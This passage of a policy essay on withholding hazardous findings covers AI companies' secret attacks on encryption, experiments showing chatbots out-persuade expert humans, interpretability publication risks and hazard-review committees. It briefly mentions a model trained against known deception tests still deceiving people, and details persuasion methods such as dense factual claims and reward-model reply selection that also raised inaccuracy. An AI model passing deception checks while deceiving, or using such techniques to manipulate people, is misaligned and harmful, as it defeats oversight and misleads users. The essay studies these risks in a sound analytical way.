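*In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography* (Goldwasser, 2026), published on 4 December, supports responsible disclosure, especially when defenders need time to understand a threat and respond, but opposes slowing the research. Shafi Goldwasser of MIT, who shared the Turing Award for work on the foundations of cryptography, argues that mathematical discoveries won't stay inside one country or a handful of AI companies, so holding back legitimate researchers does not stop adversaries from finding the same things. As she discloses,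 she co-founded Duality Technologies and so has a commercial interest in confidence in encryption, but her argument doesn't depend on it.

The companies cited Goldwasser the next day in defence of their testing. That was fair, but the argument also implies a limit to what their own secrecy can achieve. If adversaries will find the weaknesses anyway, withholding the method only delays them for an unknown time, and the value of the delay depends on how much encryption people replace before it ends. The same reasoning applies to the new safeguards on the companies' models. These will hinder some attackers, but cryptographers also use the models, as CIRG did when it estimated the resources needed for the lattice attack. Unless trusted researchers can get past the safeguards, the people best placed to check the next result will have worse tools than the companies that produced it.

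### Claims that outsiders can't check

Anyone could test the July and November results, because the HAWK attack came with working code and researchers could check the lattice papers line by line. Outsiders can't test the December claim, so they don't know whether the attack works or how much computation it requires, and they have to accept the companies' word that the danger is distant. Anthropic needed weeks to verify its own model's attack on a shortened AES, so even an honest claim of this kind could be wrong. In their statement, the companies don't identify who checked the findings.

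The companies could have offered more, but their joint statement includes neither a zero-knowledge proof nor a dated hash. Google used a zero-knowledge proof to support its claim about quantum circuits, though a similar proof here might have to name the encryption under attack. A dated hash that included a random number, which Hoskinson left out, would reveal nothing now and would eventually let everyone measure how long rediscovery took.

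In the meantime, a small group holds the knowledge. The Rupture Brief raises the concern that it is becoming the private property of two companies and the officials they consult. Those companies know which of their systems to fix first, while most others have to guess. The NSA's position is more awkward, because it both protects American encryption and breaks foreign encryption. Soghoian raises the possibility that the agency already knew of the weaknesses and was exploiting them. If so, an earlier warning could have prevented the present rush. Nobody without a security clearance can say, although Whitehouse's description of the discovery as new is slight evidence against it. *The New Crypto Wars* (Hinchcliffe, 2026), written on 7 December partly in response to proposals for NSA controls on research, argues for accountable institutions and against a permanent monopoly over discovery.

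Calling the secrecy permanent may turn out to be unfair, but the companies have set no date for ending it. The 90-day limit on secrecy common for software flaws would be reckless for encryption that will take years to replace worldwide. Anthropic and OpenAI could still commit to reviewing the decision at a stated time, such as mid-2027, when their own systems should be safe, though most other people's will still be vulnerable.

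## Persuasion techniques that work for AI and might be taught to people

Anthropic and OpenAI could withhold their attacks on encryption because people can write an attack down and keep it secret. It is less clear whether AI persuasion involves knowledge that could be withheld. Chatbots now change people's minds better than expert humans do, but that might be because they use techniques people don't know, or only because they write fast and recall a great many facts. If they use new techniques, people could be taught them, and the techniques could go through a hazard review first. If speed and recall explain the result, there is little to teach, and the danger comes from whoever has the machine.

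### AI against debaters and canvassers

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 6,923 participants and 18,978 text conversations. In the first three, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it for about 15 minutes with a person or an AI, and rated it again. Nobody told them which they were talking to. The human persuaders, who could prepare in advance and competed for cash prizes, included 56 world-championship debaters and 19 professional canvassers. The canvassers had typically held about 10,000 such conversations in their careers.

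Across the first two experiments, AI moved opinions 13.9 points further than a control conversation on a neutral topic. It beat the debaters by 6.0 points, and it beat the canvassers by 5.9 points in the third experiment.

The fourth experiment involved real money. Canvassers from a firm that used to raise funds for Save the Children asked participants to give the charity some of a £1 bonus. Compared with a control conversation, the canvassers raised 6.6 pence more per person and Claude Opus 4.6 raised 21.3 pence more.

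When the researchers surveyed people again five to ten months later, AI's effect on opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to a level too small to detect. Neither AI nor the human persuaders had a detectable effect on a new decision about donating.

### What makes a chatbot persuasive

Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues looked for the cause in an earlier and much larger study, *The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI* (*Science*, 2025). They had 19 language models argue about 707 political issues with 76,977 British adults. They gave the models one of eight instructions, including to tell stories, to appeal to the listener's moral values, to listen at length before arguing, or simply to be as persuasive as possible. The most effective instruction, to present a lot of facts and evidence, moved opinions by 10.6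 points, compared with 8.3 for the plain instruction to be persuasive. Moral appeals and listening at length did worse than the plain instruction, which doesn't fit well with theories that people mostly resist facts that conflict with their political identity.

Each additional checkable claim in a conversation was associated with about 0.3 points more persuasion. Tailoring the argument to the listener's views and background added less than half a point, even though fear of tailored propaganda has dominated public discussion since the Cambridge Analytica scandal.

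Training had a larger effect. The researchers built a reward model, which predicts how persuasive a reply will be. At each turn, the chatbot wrote at least 12 replies and sent the one with the highest score. This added 2.3 points on average for two openly available models, and made the smaller one, which can run on a laptop, as persuasive as an August 2024 version of GPT-4o. Commercial models gained well under a point, perhaps because their candidate replies were so similar that choosing among them made little difference.

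The more persuasive methods also produced less accurate claims. Overall, 81% of the models' claims were accurate, but for one version of GPT-4o, only 62% were accurate when it was told to use facts, compared with 78% under the other instructions. In the most persuasive combinations of model, training and instruction, 30% of claims were inaccurate. The falsehoods were probably a by-product of making so many claims, since telling a model to make things up did not make it more persuasive. In the 2026 experiments, participants were about as likely to think their partner had lied whether few or many of the partner's claims were false.

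So people have learned from these machines that, in a text conversation about policy, a large number of relevant facts persuades better than several techniques that persuasion researchers had favoured. This is machine-discovered knowledge only in a loose sense, because people found it by studying the models' conversations. The finding may not hold for behaviour. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026) reports sizable effects on what people did, but Hackenburg and colleagues note that dense information was less effective at producing political action than at changing attitudes.

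### Whether people can learn it

Only one experiment appears to have tried to teach people from an AI's persuasive conversations. In their second experiment, Hackenburg and colleagues gave 43 of the elite debaters a coaching tool that let them practise against the AI that had beaten them, review their own record, and see what the AI would have written at important moments. A separate group of participants talked to an AI limited to roughly the debaters' speed and message length.

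| Persuader | Words per message | Seconds before replying | Points behind the unrestricted AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Debaters before coaching | 54 | 95 | 6.0 |
| Debaters after coaching | 59 | 110 | 4.1 |
| AI at human speed and length | 55 | 92 | 4.2 |
| Unrestricted AI | 294 | Under 1 | 0 |

The coaching produced no significant gain. The gap shrank by 1.9 points, but the two figures come from separate experiments, so this could easily be chance. The coached debaters wrote slightly longer messages, at a slightly slower pace than before. At the original pace, a debater would have needed more than eight minutes to write one message as long as the AI's.

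The restricted AI did no better than the coached debaters. It made about 12 checkable claims per conversation, down from about 37, and once the researchers adjusted for the number of claims, the difference between AI and human persuaders disappeared. This is fairly good evidence that the AI's advantage comes mostly from speed and recall, but it isn't conclusive, because slowing the AI also changed the rhythm of the conversation.

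Hackenburg and colleagues had already tried a similar lesson on machines in their 2025 study. They trained models to imitate about 9,000 of the most persuasive conversations, but the models gained only 0.26 points, which was not statistically significant. AlphaZero's pupils improved a great deal from a small set of well-chosen examples, so if these conversations contained a hidden technique, one might have expected a model to learn some of it. The reward model did contain something useful, but it gives scores without reasons, so a person could learn from it only by trial and error.

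*From People to Prompts* (Tomaino, 2026) describes a possible advantage that no human could acquire. Participants debated a language model on questions such as whether morning or evening exercise is better, but some believed they were debating a person. Those who knew they were talking to an AI argued back less, because they saw little point in trying to change its mind, and were more persuaded as a result. The evidence is mixed, however. *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (Rauchfleisch and Jungherr, 2026) cites earlier work in which conversations were about equally persuasive whether people believed they were talking to an AI or a person.

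People may still be able to learn something from the AI. The debaters were already among the best in the world, so an AI that matches them at their own pace might have plenty to teach a beginner, though nobody seems to have tested this. The experimenters also blocked copying and pasting. Someone with a file of prepared arguments could send dense messages much faster than the debaters did, and anyone running a text-based campaign or a scam would presumably prepare one. But it is easier to add one sentence about facts and evidence to a chatbot's instructions, and the chatbot can learn the technique better than a person can.

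### Eight weeks of covert persuasion

In all these experiments, participants agreed to a conversation and gave it their attention. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026) tested something closer to what people usually fear, a chatbot that quietly pushes a view while people use it for other things. The study randomly assigned 3,160 people to three groups. The first used a chatbot that argued against their opinion on an economic policy whenever the subject came up naturally. The second used an ordinary chatbot, and the third used the ordinary one and then had a single, openly persuasive conversation.

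Eight weeks of covert persuasion moved attitudes by 0.034 standard deviations, or about 1 percentage point on a yes-or-no question about the policy. The single open conversation moved them by 0.36 standard deviations, or 21 points. This makes sense if persuasion depends on making many relevant claims, because a chatbot helping with a recipe has few chances to make them. Velez and colleagues conclude that survey experiments probably overstate the danger to democracies, since a chatbot can't force anyone into a debate. But the experiment covered only one policy, and a 1-point shift among a popular chatbot's users could still decide a close vote.

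Evidence from outside experiments is also reassuring so far. Tadepalli (2026), in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, argues that the large effects found in studies have not appeared in the real world, although every campaign and intelligence agency has access to the models. This is weaker evidence than the experiment, because successful covert campaigns would be hard to spot. Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don’t panic, yet*, also thinks it may be hard to turn AI's persuasive ability into real influence.

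These studies provide little evidence about fraud, because a political campaign needs to shift an average, while a fraudster needs only a few people to pay a lot. The donation experiment comes closest. In it, the AI did more than three times as well as professionals at getting strangers to give money, though the sums were tiny and the cause was real.

### What the researchers released

The two large studies made most of their methods public. In 2025, Hackenburg and colleagues published the full text of their eight instructions, along with their analysis code and aggregated data, and described how they built the reward model. They withheld the raw conversations to protect privacy. Their data statement does not mention the trained models.

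The 2026 team also published its instructions, data and code, but released only 24 example transcripts. The UK AI Security Institute, which funded the work, doesn't allow researchers to share the rest with third parties. One reason is that the transcripts often contain personal data. The other, Hackenburg and colleagues explain, is that anyone could train more persuasive models on transcripts labelled with how far each person's opinion moved.

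This is a sensible place to draw the line. The instructions are short and easy to guess, so hiding them would achieve little, while the reward model needed 56,283 labelled conversations. Someone starting from nothing would have to collect their own. If each conversation took 15 minutes, at the £12 an hour that the 2026 participants earned, this would cost about £169,000. That would put off a lone extremist but not a government or a national campaign. It may not put off an established scam operation either, because its chat logs already record which targets paid.

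Publishing the instructions also helped defenders. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr used the most effective one to build a chatbot, so they could test warnings as a defence against the strongest known version of the technique.

### The University of Zurich experiment on Reddit

In April 2025 the moderators of r/ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where people post an opinion and invite others to argue against it, revealed that researchers at the University of Zurich had experimented on its members without their knowledge. AI-run accounts had posted 1,783 comments over about four months, according to The Decoder's *Researchers used AI to manipulate Reddit users, scrapped study after backlash*. The researchers counted how often the original posters awarded a "delta", which marks a comment that changed their view.

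The moderators filed an ethics complaint. Live Science's *AI researchers ran a secret experiment on Reddit users* quotes Ben Lee, Reddit's chief legal officer, calling the experiment "deeply wrong on both a moral and legal level". Reddit banned the accounts and prepared formal legal demands. The university gave the lead researcher a warning but stood by its approval of the study, according to Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* (2025). Its ethics committee, which has only an advisory role, promised stricter reviews and consultation with online communities. The researchers then decided not to publish, the university told 404 Media (*Reddit Issuing Formal Legal Demands Against Researchers Who Conducted Secret AI Experiment*).

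The protests were about the lack of consent, not about what others could do with the result, so this case doesn't belong with the dangerous findings that were withheld. If the forum's members had agreed to take part, the objection would have disappeared but any hazard would have remained. In the large voter studies, by contrast, participants knew they were talking to an AI and received a full explanation afterwards, according to AIhub's *AI chatbots can effectively sway voters in either direction* (2026). The researchers also randomised the direction of persuasion so as not to shift opinion overall. They published results at least as useful to a manipulator, with no comparable outcry.

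The Zurich decision not to publish would have been a poor way to keep the results secret, since a summary became public anyway and included the finding that the AI comments had changed minds more often than most human users' comments did. A better reason not to publish work of this kind is that a paper would reward researchers for experimenting on people without asking them, and this applies just as strongly when the result is harmless.

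### Nothing to patch, and the same technique for everyone

People tend to give way to a long list of plausible facts, and nobody can patch this tendency as they would a software flaw. Most people would also want to keep it, because they learn by changing their minds when the evidence changes. With no fix possible, keeping persuasion techniques secret can at most delay the harm.

A reviewer also can't sort the techniques into good and bad ones, because a health service answering fears about vaccines and a fraudster with a fake investment would use the same method. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (2026), Costello, Pelrine and colleagues had models argue for or against conspiracy theories with 3,996 Americans who were unsure about them. The models moved belief substantially in both directions, and people who heard the case for a conspiracy rated the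 AI as more informative than those who heard the case against it did.

Simon distinguishes persuasion, which gives people reasons they can inspect and reject, from manipulation, which deceives them. The distinction is sound, but it applies to what a persuader says in a particular conversation, and reviewers assess a technique's hazards before any conversation has taken place.

Controls on the models may work better. When Costello and colleagues told a model to give only accurate information, it became far less effective at promoting conspiracies, and one model, GPT-5.2, refused almost every time. This rule leaves most honest persuasion alone, whereas no decision about publishing the technique could do so. But it restricts only people who use a model whose developer enforces it. The small open model in the 2025 study, with its reward model attached, would argue for any position its owner chose.

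### Whether warnings protect people

The usual argument for publishing anyway is that people who know about a technique can resist it. Two papers from the summer of 2026 report tests of a simple version of this idea. In *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion*, Orchinik and Rand (2026) showed some of their 3,208 American participants a short warning before a political conversation with a chatbot. The warning said that someone can instruct a chatbot to persuade and that it may present information selectively. It reduced the change in people's opinions by 48% (95% confidence interval 37% to 60%) and did not significantly reduce their trust in AI generally. Also telling participants which side the chatbot would argue for made no detectable difference.

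Rauchfleisch and Jungherr compared two kinds of notice about a chatbot among 1,500 British adults. The chatbot shifted opinions by 12.6 points with no notice and by 13.1 points with a prominent label marking the content as AI-generated. The shift was 6.3 points when the notice also quoted the chatbot's instructions, including the one to hide its aim. The label alone probably failed because nearly everyone already knew they were talking to an AI. Since August 2026, European law has required companies to tell people they are talking to an AI, but not what the AI is trying to do.

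These results are a weaker argument for publication than they seem. The general warning halved the effect even though the only technique it explained was one-sided use of information, so people may only need to know that someone is trying to persuade them. If so, the public can get most of the protection without access to labelled transcripts or a trained persuasion model. Researchers who build and test defences may need more, but tiered access would suit them better than full publication.

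The protection may also wear off as people get used to the warnings, and none of these experiments tested fraud. In all of them, a neutral third party gave the warning just before the conversation, whereas a fraudster's target would have to remember a general lesson at the right moment. Disclosure would also put honest persuaders at a disadvantage, because fraudsters could disclose nothing. A health agency that disclosed its aims could lose half its effect. It could also lose some goodwill, since participants who saw the chatbot's instructions judged the campaign behind it more harshly and supported stronger penalties against it.

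## Whether to publish interpretability findings

Hackenburg and colleagues kept their labelled conversations private because anyone could have used them to train a more persuasive model. Interpretability researchers have a similar but broader worry, since almost any explanation of how a model works might help someone build a stronger one. A model that has learned about viruses or human genes poses a separate danger, because its internal workings may contain hazardous facts about the world. These two dangers call for different reviewers, though people often treat them as one when they ask whether interpretability findings are safe to publish. A machine-learning engineer can judge whether a result would speed up training but probably not whether a pattern in a genome is dangerous, and a virologist is in the opposite position.

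### Helping others build stronger models

In *Should we publish mechanistic interpretability research?* (April 2023), AI safety researchers Marius Hobbhahn and Lawrence Chan describe three ways interpretability research could make AI more capable. Making a network easier to understand might also make it perform better, though they knew of no example. Interpretability tools might speed up ordinary development by showing engineers whether a model has learned a particular concept. Or a finding might inspire a new design. The third had already happened twice, in papers whose authors confirmed drawing on Anthropic's work on induction heads, the parts of a language model that find an earlier occurrence of the current text and predict that whatever followed it then will follow again.

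Hobbhahn and Chan recommended publishing most work widely and showing the riskiest to a few trusted people first. They thought a paper describing one more circuit in a network carried very little risk, and a basic discovery about how networks store information carried much more. They also warned that a few publications will account for most of the effect, good or bad, so a series of harmless papers doesn't show that the next one will be harmless.

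They suspected that interpretability would become useful for safety and for capabilities at about the same rate. If so, the lack of harm up to 2023 was little reassurance, since the field may have been harmless only because it was not yet useful for anything. A contributor to their post, identified only as Lucius, thought that proper safety work would require understanding networks well enough to write a model as good as GPT-2 (a language model from 2019) by hand, without training it. Lucius expected anyone with that understanding to see how to make networks much stronger.

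Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that studies the dangers of advanced AI, guessed in *If interpretability research goes well, it may get dangerous* (2023) that the field was not yet close to any dangerous insight and that secrecy would hinder its growth. But he expected researchers to find serious improvements to AI before they had learned enough to make it safe, and he wanted them to stop publishing openly before that point. They would then share results freely within a network of organisations whose members had promised not to use them to build stronger models.

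Conjecture, a London AI company, had already written rules for keeping such secrets. Its *Internal Infohazard Policy*, published in 2022, classifies every project as secret, private or public. Only people on a written list may know about a secret project, while a private one is open to particular groups. Staff can ask for a new project to be made secret, and a coordinator who knows all the secrets must justify any refusal. A private project can become public only if everyone working on it and a strong majority of trusted outsiders agree.

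The company keeps its lists short because secrets get harder to keep as more people learn them. If each person has a 99% chance of keeping a secret, a group of 30 has a 74% chance of keeping it. If each has a 95% chance, the group's chance is 21%. With 300 members who were each 99% reliable, Soares's network would keep a secret about 5% of the time, and each member would have to be about 99.8% reliable for the network to have an even chance. This assumes that people leak independently, which is a little too pessimistic for a group that chooses its members carefully.

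Critics of secrecy replied that far more people work on making AI stronger than on understanding it, so publication helps the smaller field more. In the comments on Hobbhahn and Chan's post, an academic from Melbourne added that colleagues in machine learning were going to publish something anyway, and that interpretability was a better subject than most. Another commenter compared interpretability tools to early cars, which improved through thousands of small changes by the people who used them. That commenter would accept AI being six months more advanced in five years if everyone could look inside their models by then.

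Replication is rare even for published work. In a pilot sample of ten alignment papers, two of them on interpretability, Navaie found none that cited an independent check of its central claim. The sample is small, so the true share of papers that cite one could be as high as 28%. But if published papers get so little checking, secret ones would presumably get less.

Much of the disagreement is about how the field makes progress. If progress depends on a few large insights, a small group could keep them private without losing much, but if it depends on tools that improve with use, secrecy would leave everyone with bad tools. Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, thought that which project to choose mattered more than whether to publish, since research that would do harm if published is mostly not worth doing.

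Hobbhahn and Chan give another reason for withholding findings, specific to tests for deception. A developer who knows exactly how a test works might train a model until it passes, and the model could still deceive people in ways the test doesn't cover. Hobbhahn and Chan therefore advise keeping some tests in reserve. This is a better case for secrecy than the general worry about capabilities, because such a test loses much of its value once developers train against it.

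### What has happened since 2023

The best-documented case of interpretability helping to improve AI starts with H3, a design intended as an alternative to the transformer, which most language models use. H3 helped prompt Hobbhahn and Chan's post. *Interpretability Externalities Case Study* uses H3 to argue that most good interpretability research should stay unpublished, although it calls designs of this type unlikely to become the state of the art. Chan replied in the discussion of that case study that H3 shouldn't change anyone's mind much.

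Hyena, a later design from the same Stanford laboratory, also drew on Anthropic's interpretability work. Evo 2, the open genome model released in February 2025, uses a descendant of Hyena. *Genome modeling and design across all domains of life with Evo 2*, by Brixi, Durrant and colleagues, reports that this design processes sequences of a million DNA letters up to three times as fast as a well-optimised transformer. Research into how language models repeat text therefore contributed something to a model that writes genomes. It is hard to say how much, because engineers were looking for faster designs anyway and had other sources of ideas.

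*Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research* claims more broadly that close study of attention, the mechanism a transformer uses to combine information from different parts of a text, has led to many fundamental improvements. Much of that study was informal and relied on intuition and trial and error. If it counts as interpretability, the worry about capabilities is well founded, but a rule against publishing such work would also have to cover much ordinary engineering.

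A more direct example is from 2026, when Goodfire, an interpretability company, worked with the Mayo Clinic to predict which variants in human DNA cause disease. The researchers left Evo 2 unchanged and trained a probe, a small classifier, on its activations. Goodfire's *Explaining 4.2 million genetic variants with state-of-the-art, interpretable predictions* reports a score of 0.997 on 839,000 variants, which means that the probe ranked a randomly chosen harmful variant above a randomly chosen harmless one 99.7% of the time. The probe did better than the existing methods Goodfire compared it with. This is only one specialised task, but it shows that people can sometimes get more out of a model by reading its activations than by using its ordinary output.

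None of these cases produced a gain close to the one Soares and Lucius expected. But the public evidence is incomplete, because a company that made a large gain this way would have good commercial reasons to keep it secret. For now, the evidence favours publishing most of this work, except reserved tests and results that clearly help engineers more than they help anyone understand a model.

### What researchers have extracted from biological models

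Researchers searched AlphaZero for directions that explained particular choices, but in biological models they usually look for thousands of concepts at once. They train a sparse autoencoder, a second network that rewrites each list of activations as a combination of a few "features" from a large set. They then check which stretches of DNA or protein activate each feature. *InterPLM* (Simon and Zou, 2024) applied this method to a protein model and found up to 2,548 interpretable features in a single layer, which corresponded to as many as 143 known biological concepts.

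Goodfire's *Interpreting Evo 2* describes similar work with the Arc Institute. The researchers found features for the boundaries between coding and non-coding parts of genes, for the shapes proteins fold into, and for prophages (viral DNA inside bacterial genomes). The prophage feature also responded to the short pieces of viral DNA that bacteria store as a defence, even when the researchers scrambled those pieces. This suggests that Evo 2 had learned where such pieces occur rather than just recognising memorised viruses. The researchers also used features to mark genes in the woolly mammoth genome, which was not in the training data.

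Biologists already knew almost all of these concepts. The researchers searched for features that matched labelled examples, so they mostly found what somebody had already labelled. The Mayo Clinic work has the same limit. Goodfire acknowledges that the probes it uses to explain variants can find only known mechanisms.

A finding from January 2026 looks more like machine-discovered knowledge. Prima Mente, a biotechnology company, used its model Pleiades to detect Alzheimer's disease from fragments of DNA in the blood. GEN reports that Pleiades was trained on human genetic data. Goodfire examined the model's internals and found that it relied mainly on the lengths of the fragments. Goodfire then built a simple classifier that used only fragment lengths and scored 0.78 on the same scale as the variant probe, where guessing would score 0.5. That score is encouraging for a pilot study but too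 low for a diagnosis. Goodfire's *Life Sciences* calls the finding the first major one in the natural sciences to come from reverse-engineering a foundation model, meaning a large model trained for general use. It is hard to see how anyone could use the result to do harm.

Goodfire doesn't mention a hazard review in either of its posts about Evo 2. It may have held one anyway, and the features it describes hardly needed one. But in announcing its collaboration with the Mayo Clinic, the company describes the project as a way to learn what genome models have captured about biology. The same steps applied to a model of pathogens could produce something dangerous. For example, a general rule about what makes pathogens harder to treat might be worse than a single harmful design, because people could apply it to many organisms and remember it without keeping a file.

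A review of Goodfire's findings would also cover only the features that Goodfire chose to examine. Anyone can download Evo 2 and *Evo 2 Layer 26 Mixed*, the autoencoder used to interpret it, and browse some of the features on a public website. *Sparse Autoencoders for Single-Cell Models* describes how one researcher trained an autoencoder for every layer of two models of human cells, 30 layers in all. A researcher working alone may have no institution to review the results.

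### Leaving viruses out of the training data

The developers of Evo 2, like those of the first Evo model, left harmful viruses out of its training data. They excluded viruses that infect eukaryotes, a group that includes people, other animals and plants. Brixi and colleagues tested the effect and found that Evo 2 was poor at predicting the sequences of these viruses. Its scores for mutations in proteins from human viruses did not correlate with the effects measured in laboratories, and when testers tried to make it produce such proteins, its output was close to random.

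Leaving data out of training limits what people can extract from a model as well as what they can design with it. A feature can only summarise regularities that the model has learned, so a model that can't predict which mutations matter to a human virus probably contains no readable rule about them. The tests don't quite establish this, because they measured the model's predictions and generated sequences rather than its activations, and the Mayo Clinic probe did better than existing methods by reading activations directly. A stricter test would be to train a probe on Evo 2's activations for human viruses and compare it with a probe on a model that had learned nothing about biology.

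The precaution also covers only some of the danger. Evo 2's training data still included the human genome and the genomes of bacteria, some of which cause disease. Further training might also undo the exclusion, as it did with the first Evo model. The missing data makes the model less useful for vaccine research as well as for attacks. *The time window before biological AI spreads* adds that outsiders can't easily judge the capabilities of models trained on private or state-controlled data, whose developers may not have excluded anything.

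Other developers have kept some human viruses in their training data. *Protein Set Transformer*, which describes a model of viral proteins, judges the model's risk to be low, partly because only 0.2% of the viruses in its training data infect humans. *Extending protein language models to a viral genomic scale* describes two models whose training data include human pathogens. It argues that they are much less risky than Evo because they produce embeddings, lists of numbers that summarise a sequence, and were not designed to write new genomes. This answers the worry about designed viruses well, but it doesn't address the risk of someone extracting hazardous knowledge from the models, since an interpretability researcher would read the embeddings. A model that can't design a virus may therefore contain more hazardous knowledge than one that can.

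### Incentives to publish and to withhold

Academic researchers have strong personal reasons to publish. Hobbhahn and Chan describe publications as the most important resource for an academic career and the most obvious way for a newcomer to get noticed by an employer. A researcher who withholds a dangerous finding gets neither benefit, and few people will ever know the finding existed. The Melbourne academic expected colleagues who moved into interpretability to choose interesting or prestigious subjects, and so to drift towards work that also helps capabilities.

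Companies that sell interpretability have a similar incentive, because they need customers and investors to believe that their methods find things. Goodfire promotes its Alzheimer's result as a historic first on its life sciences page. A firm in this position has an obvious reason to announce discoveries early and describe them as important, though this isn't evidence that the result raised Goodfire's valuation. Larger companies also stand to gain. Amodei has written that interpretability can help people understand the patterns AI finds in DNA and proteins, where predictions alone give little insight.

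Commercial competition, however, gives companies a reason to withhold findings. In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that Google DeepMind had made it harder for its researchers to publish and was delaying some papers on generative AI by six months to protect its competitive position. The company's interpretability researchers did not stop publishing altogether. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) has two co-authors from Google DeepMind, alongside researchers from Anthropic, several universities and smaller groups. But a list of open problems helps a rival much less than a method for training a better model would.

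Commercial secrecy can reduce a hazard by accident. If an interpretability result would speed up AI development, a company that hides it from competitors slows them down. But the company may also hide a result that would help competitors make their models safer. Anthropic said in 2023 that it decides on each release separately and formally reviews difficult cases, but that it would not be responsible to discuss in detail what it considers safe to publish. Outsiders therefore can't tell whether research went unpublished because it was dangerous, commercially valuable or unfinished.

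Concern for its reputation can lead a company either to publish or to withhold, because publishing safety research improves a reputation for safety but publishing its own failures may damage it. In AI Now Institute's *AI company Anthropic amends core safety principle amid growing competition in sector*, the institute's chief AI scientist, Heidy Khlaaf, accuses Anthropic of using a "veneer of safety" to market itself. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that the company redacted an incident from a risk report, although Claude read the account and judged that Anthropic could publish it in some form. Anthropic did disclose the embarrassing failure in the headline, and says it discloses such failures partly so that other developers will check for them. The redaction may have been justified, but nobody outside the company can check.

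Conjecture tried to prevent this confusion by limiting its policy to information that would speed up progress towards artificial general intelligence (AI about as capable as people). The policy explicitly excludes information that would only harm the company's reputation. It also doesn't cover dangerous facts about biology, so it has no rule for handling one that an employee extracts from a model.

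### Navaie's committee for hazard exceptions

Navaie proposes a procedure to stop researchers from using "information hazard" as an excuse for selective secrecy. Anyone who wants to withhold part of a study would have to convene a committee of at least three: the lead researcher, a safety reviewer unconnected with the study, and an outside expert in the subject. A company could substitute its own safety team for the outside expert if the necessary knowledge is proprietary. The company would still need a named outsider when researchers claim to reduce the risk of catastrophic failure, and a standing board with recorded minutes when people will use that claim to justify releasing a model.

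The committee signs a form that states who could misuse the material and how, how likely and serious the harm would be, and whether redaction or controlled access would be enough. On the same form, the committee sets the level of disclosure and a date or condition for reconsidering it. If any part is missing, the committee has a reason to refuse the restriction. A public log lists the kind of material withheld, the level of disclosure, the review date and the members' names. Anyone can appeal on the grounds that the restriction is too broad, the committee was not independent enough or the review date has passed. A new committee hears the appeal, and at least half its members must not have taken part in the original decision.

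This would make it harder to pass off a commercial decision as a safety decision. Google DeepMind's reported delays would fail the committee's test, because wanting to stay ahead of competitors is not an account of who could misuse a paper. Navaie's wider scheme would still let the company cite commercial confidentiality, but readers would know that was the reason. Anthropic's redacted incident would have a review date and a list of people answerable for the decision. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) already provides for external review of risk reports, and The Next Web notes that the trust overseeing the company can demand an outside audit but has not asked for one. Anyone could start an appeal, whether or not the trust acted.

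A company could avoid all this by never announcing the study, since outsiders can't appeal against a restriction they don't know about. Independent reviewers would also be hard to find in such a small field. Many obvious reviewers of an interpretability paper have written papers together, as Sharkey and colleagues did, or may one day want a job at the company whose work they review.

The procedure does much less to stop people publishing too much. Its committee meets only when somebody wants to withhold something, so an academic who needs a paper or a start-up that needs an announcement can publish without consulting anyone. Withholding requires a form, a committee and a public signature, which could make a busy researcher more likely to publish. Navaie designed the scheme for claims about AI safety, and its requirements become stricter as more people rely on a claim. But a newly extracted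 fact about a pathogen can be dangerous even if nobody relies on it. For biological models, the committee would have to review some decisions to publish as well.

The public log could create its own hazards. An adversary might learn from it what kind of material to look for, and the members' names would reveal whom to threaten, as Gidney feared with the zero-knowledge proof. A committee could publish a dated hash of the entry and reveal the text later, but nobody could appeal against an entry they couldn't read. Conjecture, at the other extreme, prefers staff to share secrets by word of mouth, and would ideally keep people who don't need to know from learning even how many secret projects exist. That makes leaks less likely but leaves an auditor very little to examine.

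Navaie has used eight papers to test whether people can score papers consistently against the wider code, but has not tested whether these committees would make good decisions. The much larger bird flu board split over Fouchier's paper. A committee of three, one of whom wrote the paper under review, might agree more easily without being any more likely to be right.

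## Who has the authority to withhold a finding

Navaie's committee could tell a researcher that there was no good reason to withhold part of a study, but it couldn't stop anyone from publishing. Most other groups that have tried to influence these decisions also lacked that power. Whoever held the finding usually decided, and others could only advise, ask or complain afterwards.

| Decider | Power to withhold | What it can know | Answers to |
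|---|---|---|---|
| Individual researcher | Can stay silent, or publish in minutes | The method, but rarely who else has it | Employer, colleagues |
| Company | Controls the model, its output and its staff's access | Everything its staff have noticed, including failed attempts | Owners, and courts if harm follows |
| Outside expert group | None, unless the holder agrees | Whatever the holder shows it | Mostly its own reputation |
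| Journal | Can refuse a paper or ask for cuts | The manuscript and referees' opinions | Publisher and readers |
| Government | Some legal powers, and a good deal of informal pressure | Intelligence about adversaries | Courts, legislators and voters, if they find out |
| The model | Can refuse a task or leave something out | The finding, perhaps before any person | Nobody, though its developer can retrain it |

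The person who understands a finding best is often badly placed to judge its danger. Gidney knew the withheld quantum circuits better than almost anyone, but judging how soon a hostile government could use them requires access to intelligence that an engineer doesn't have. A government may have that access but need the engineer to explain the circuits. A body such as the Cryptography Incident Review Group can add independent expertise, but only after whoever holds the finding decides to ask for it.

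Journals had more power to withhold a finding before authors could post papers online without them. In 1939 the physicist Leo Szilard asked colleagues to hold back results on nuclear fission. Frédéric Joliot's group in Paris published anyway, and others then saw little point in silence. The next year American journals agreed to send papers on fission to a committee, which asked authors to delay them. This kept the results secret, but in 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flerov noticed that Americans had stopped publishing on the subject, suspected that they were building a bomb, and wrote to Stalin.

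The company that runs the model has the most practical power, since it can decide what the model looks for. According to The Information's *OpenAI Tells Researchers to Steer Clear of Cryptography-Breaking Math*, OpenAI's chief research officer, Mark Chen, told staff to stop using the company's AI on mathematical problems that might break encryption. If the company never finds an attack, it avoids the hard choice of whether to withhold it, and nobody can leak or steal it. But defenders also get no warning, and outsiders can't tell which weaknesses the company would have found.

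### When several people hold the same finding

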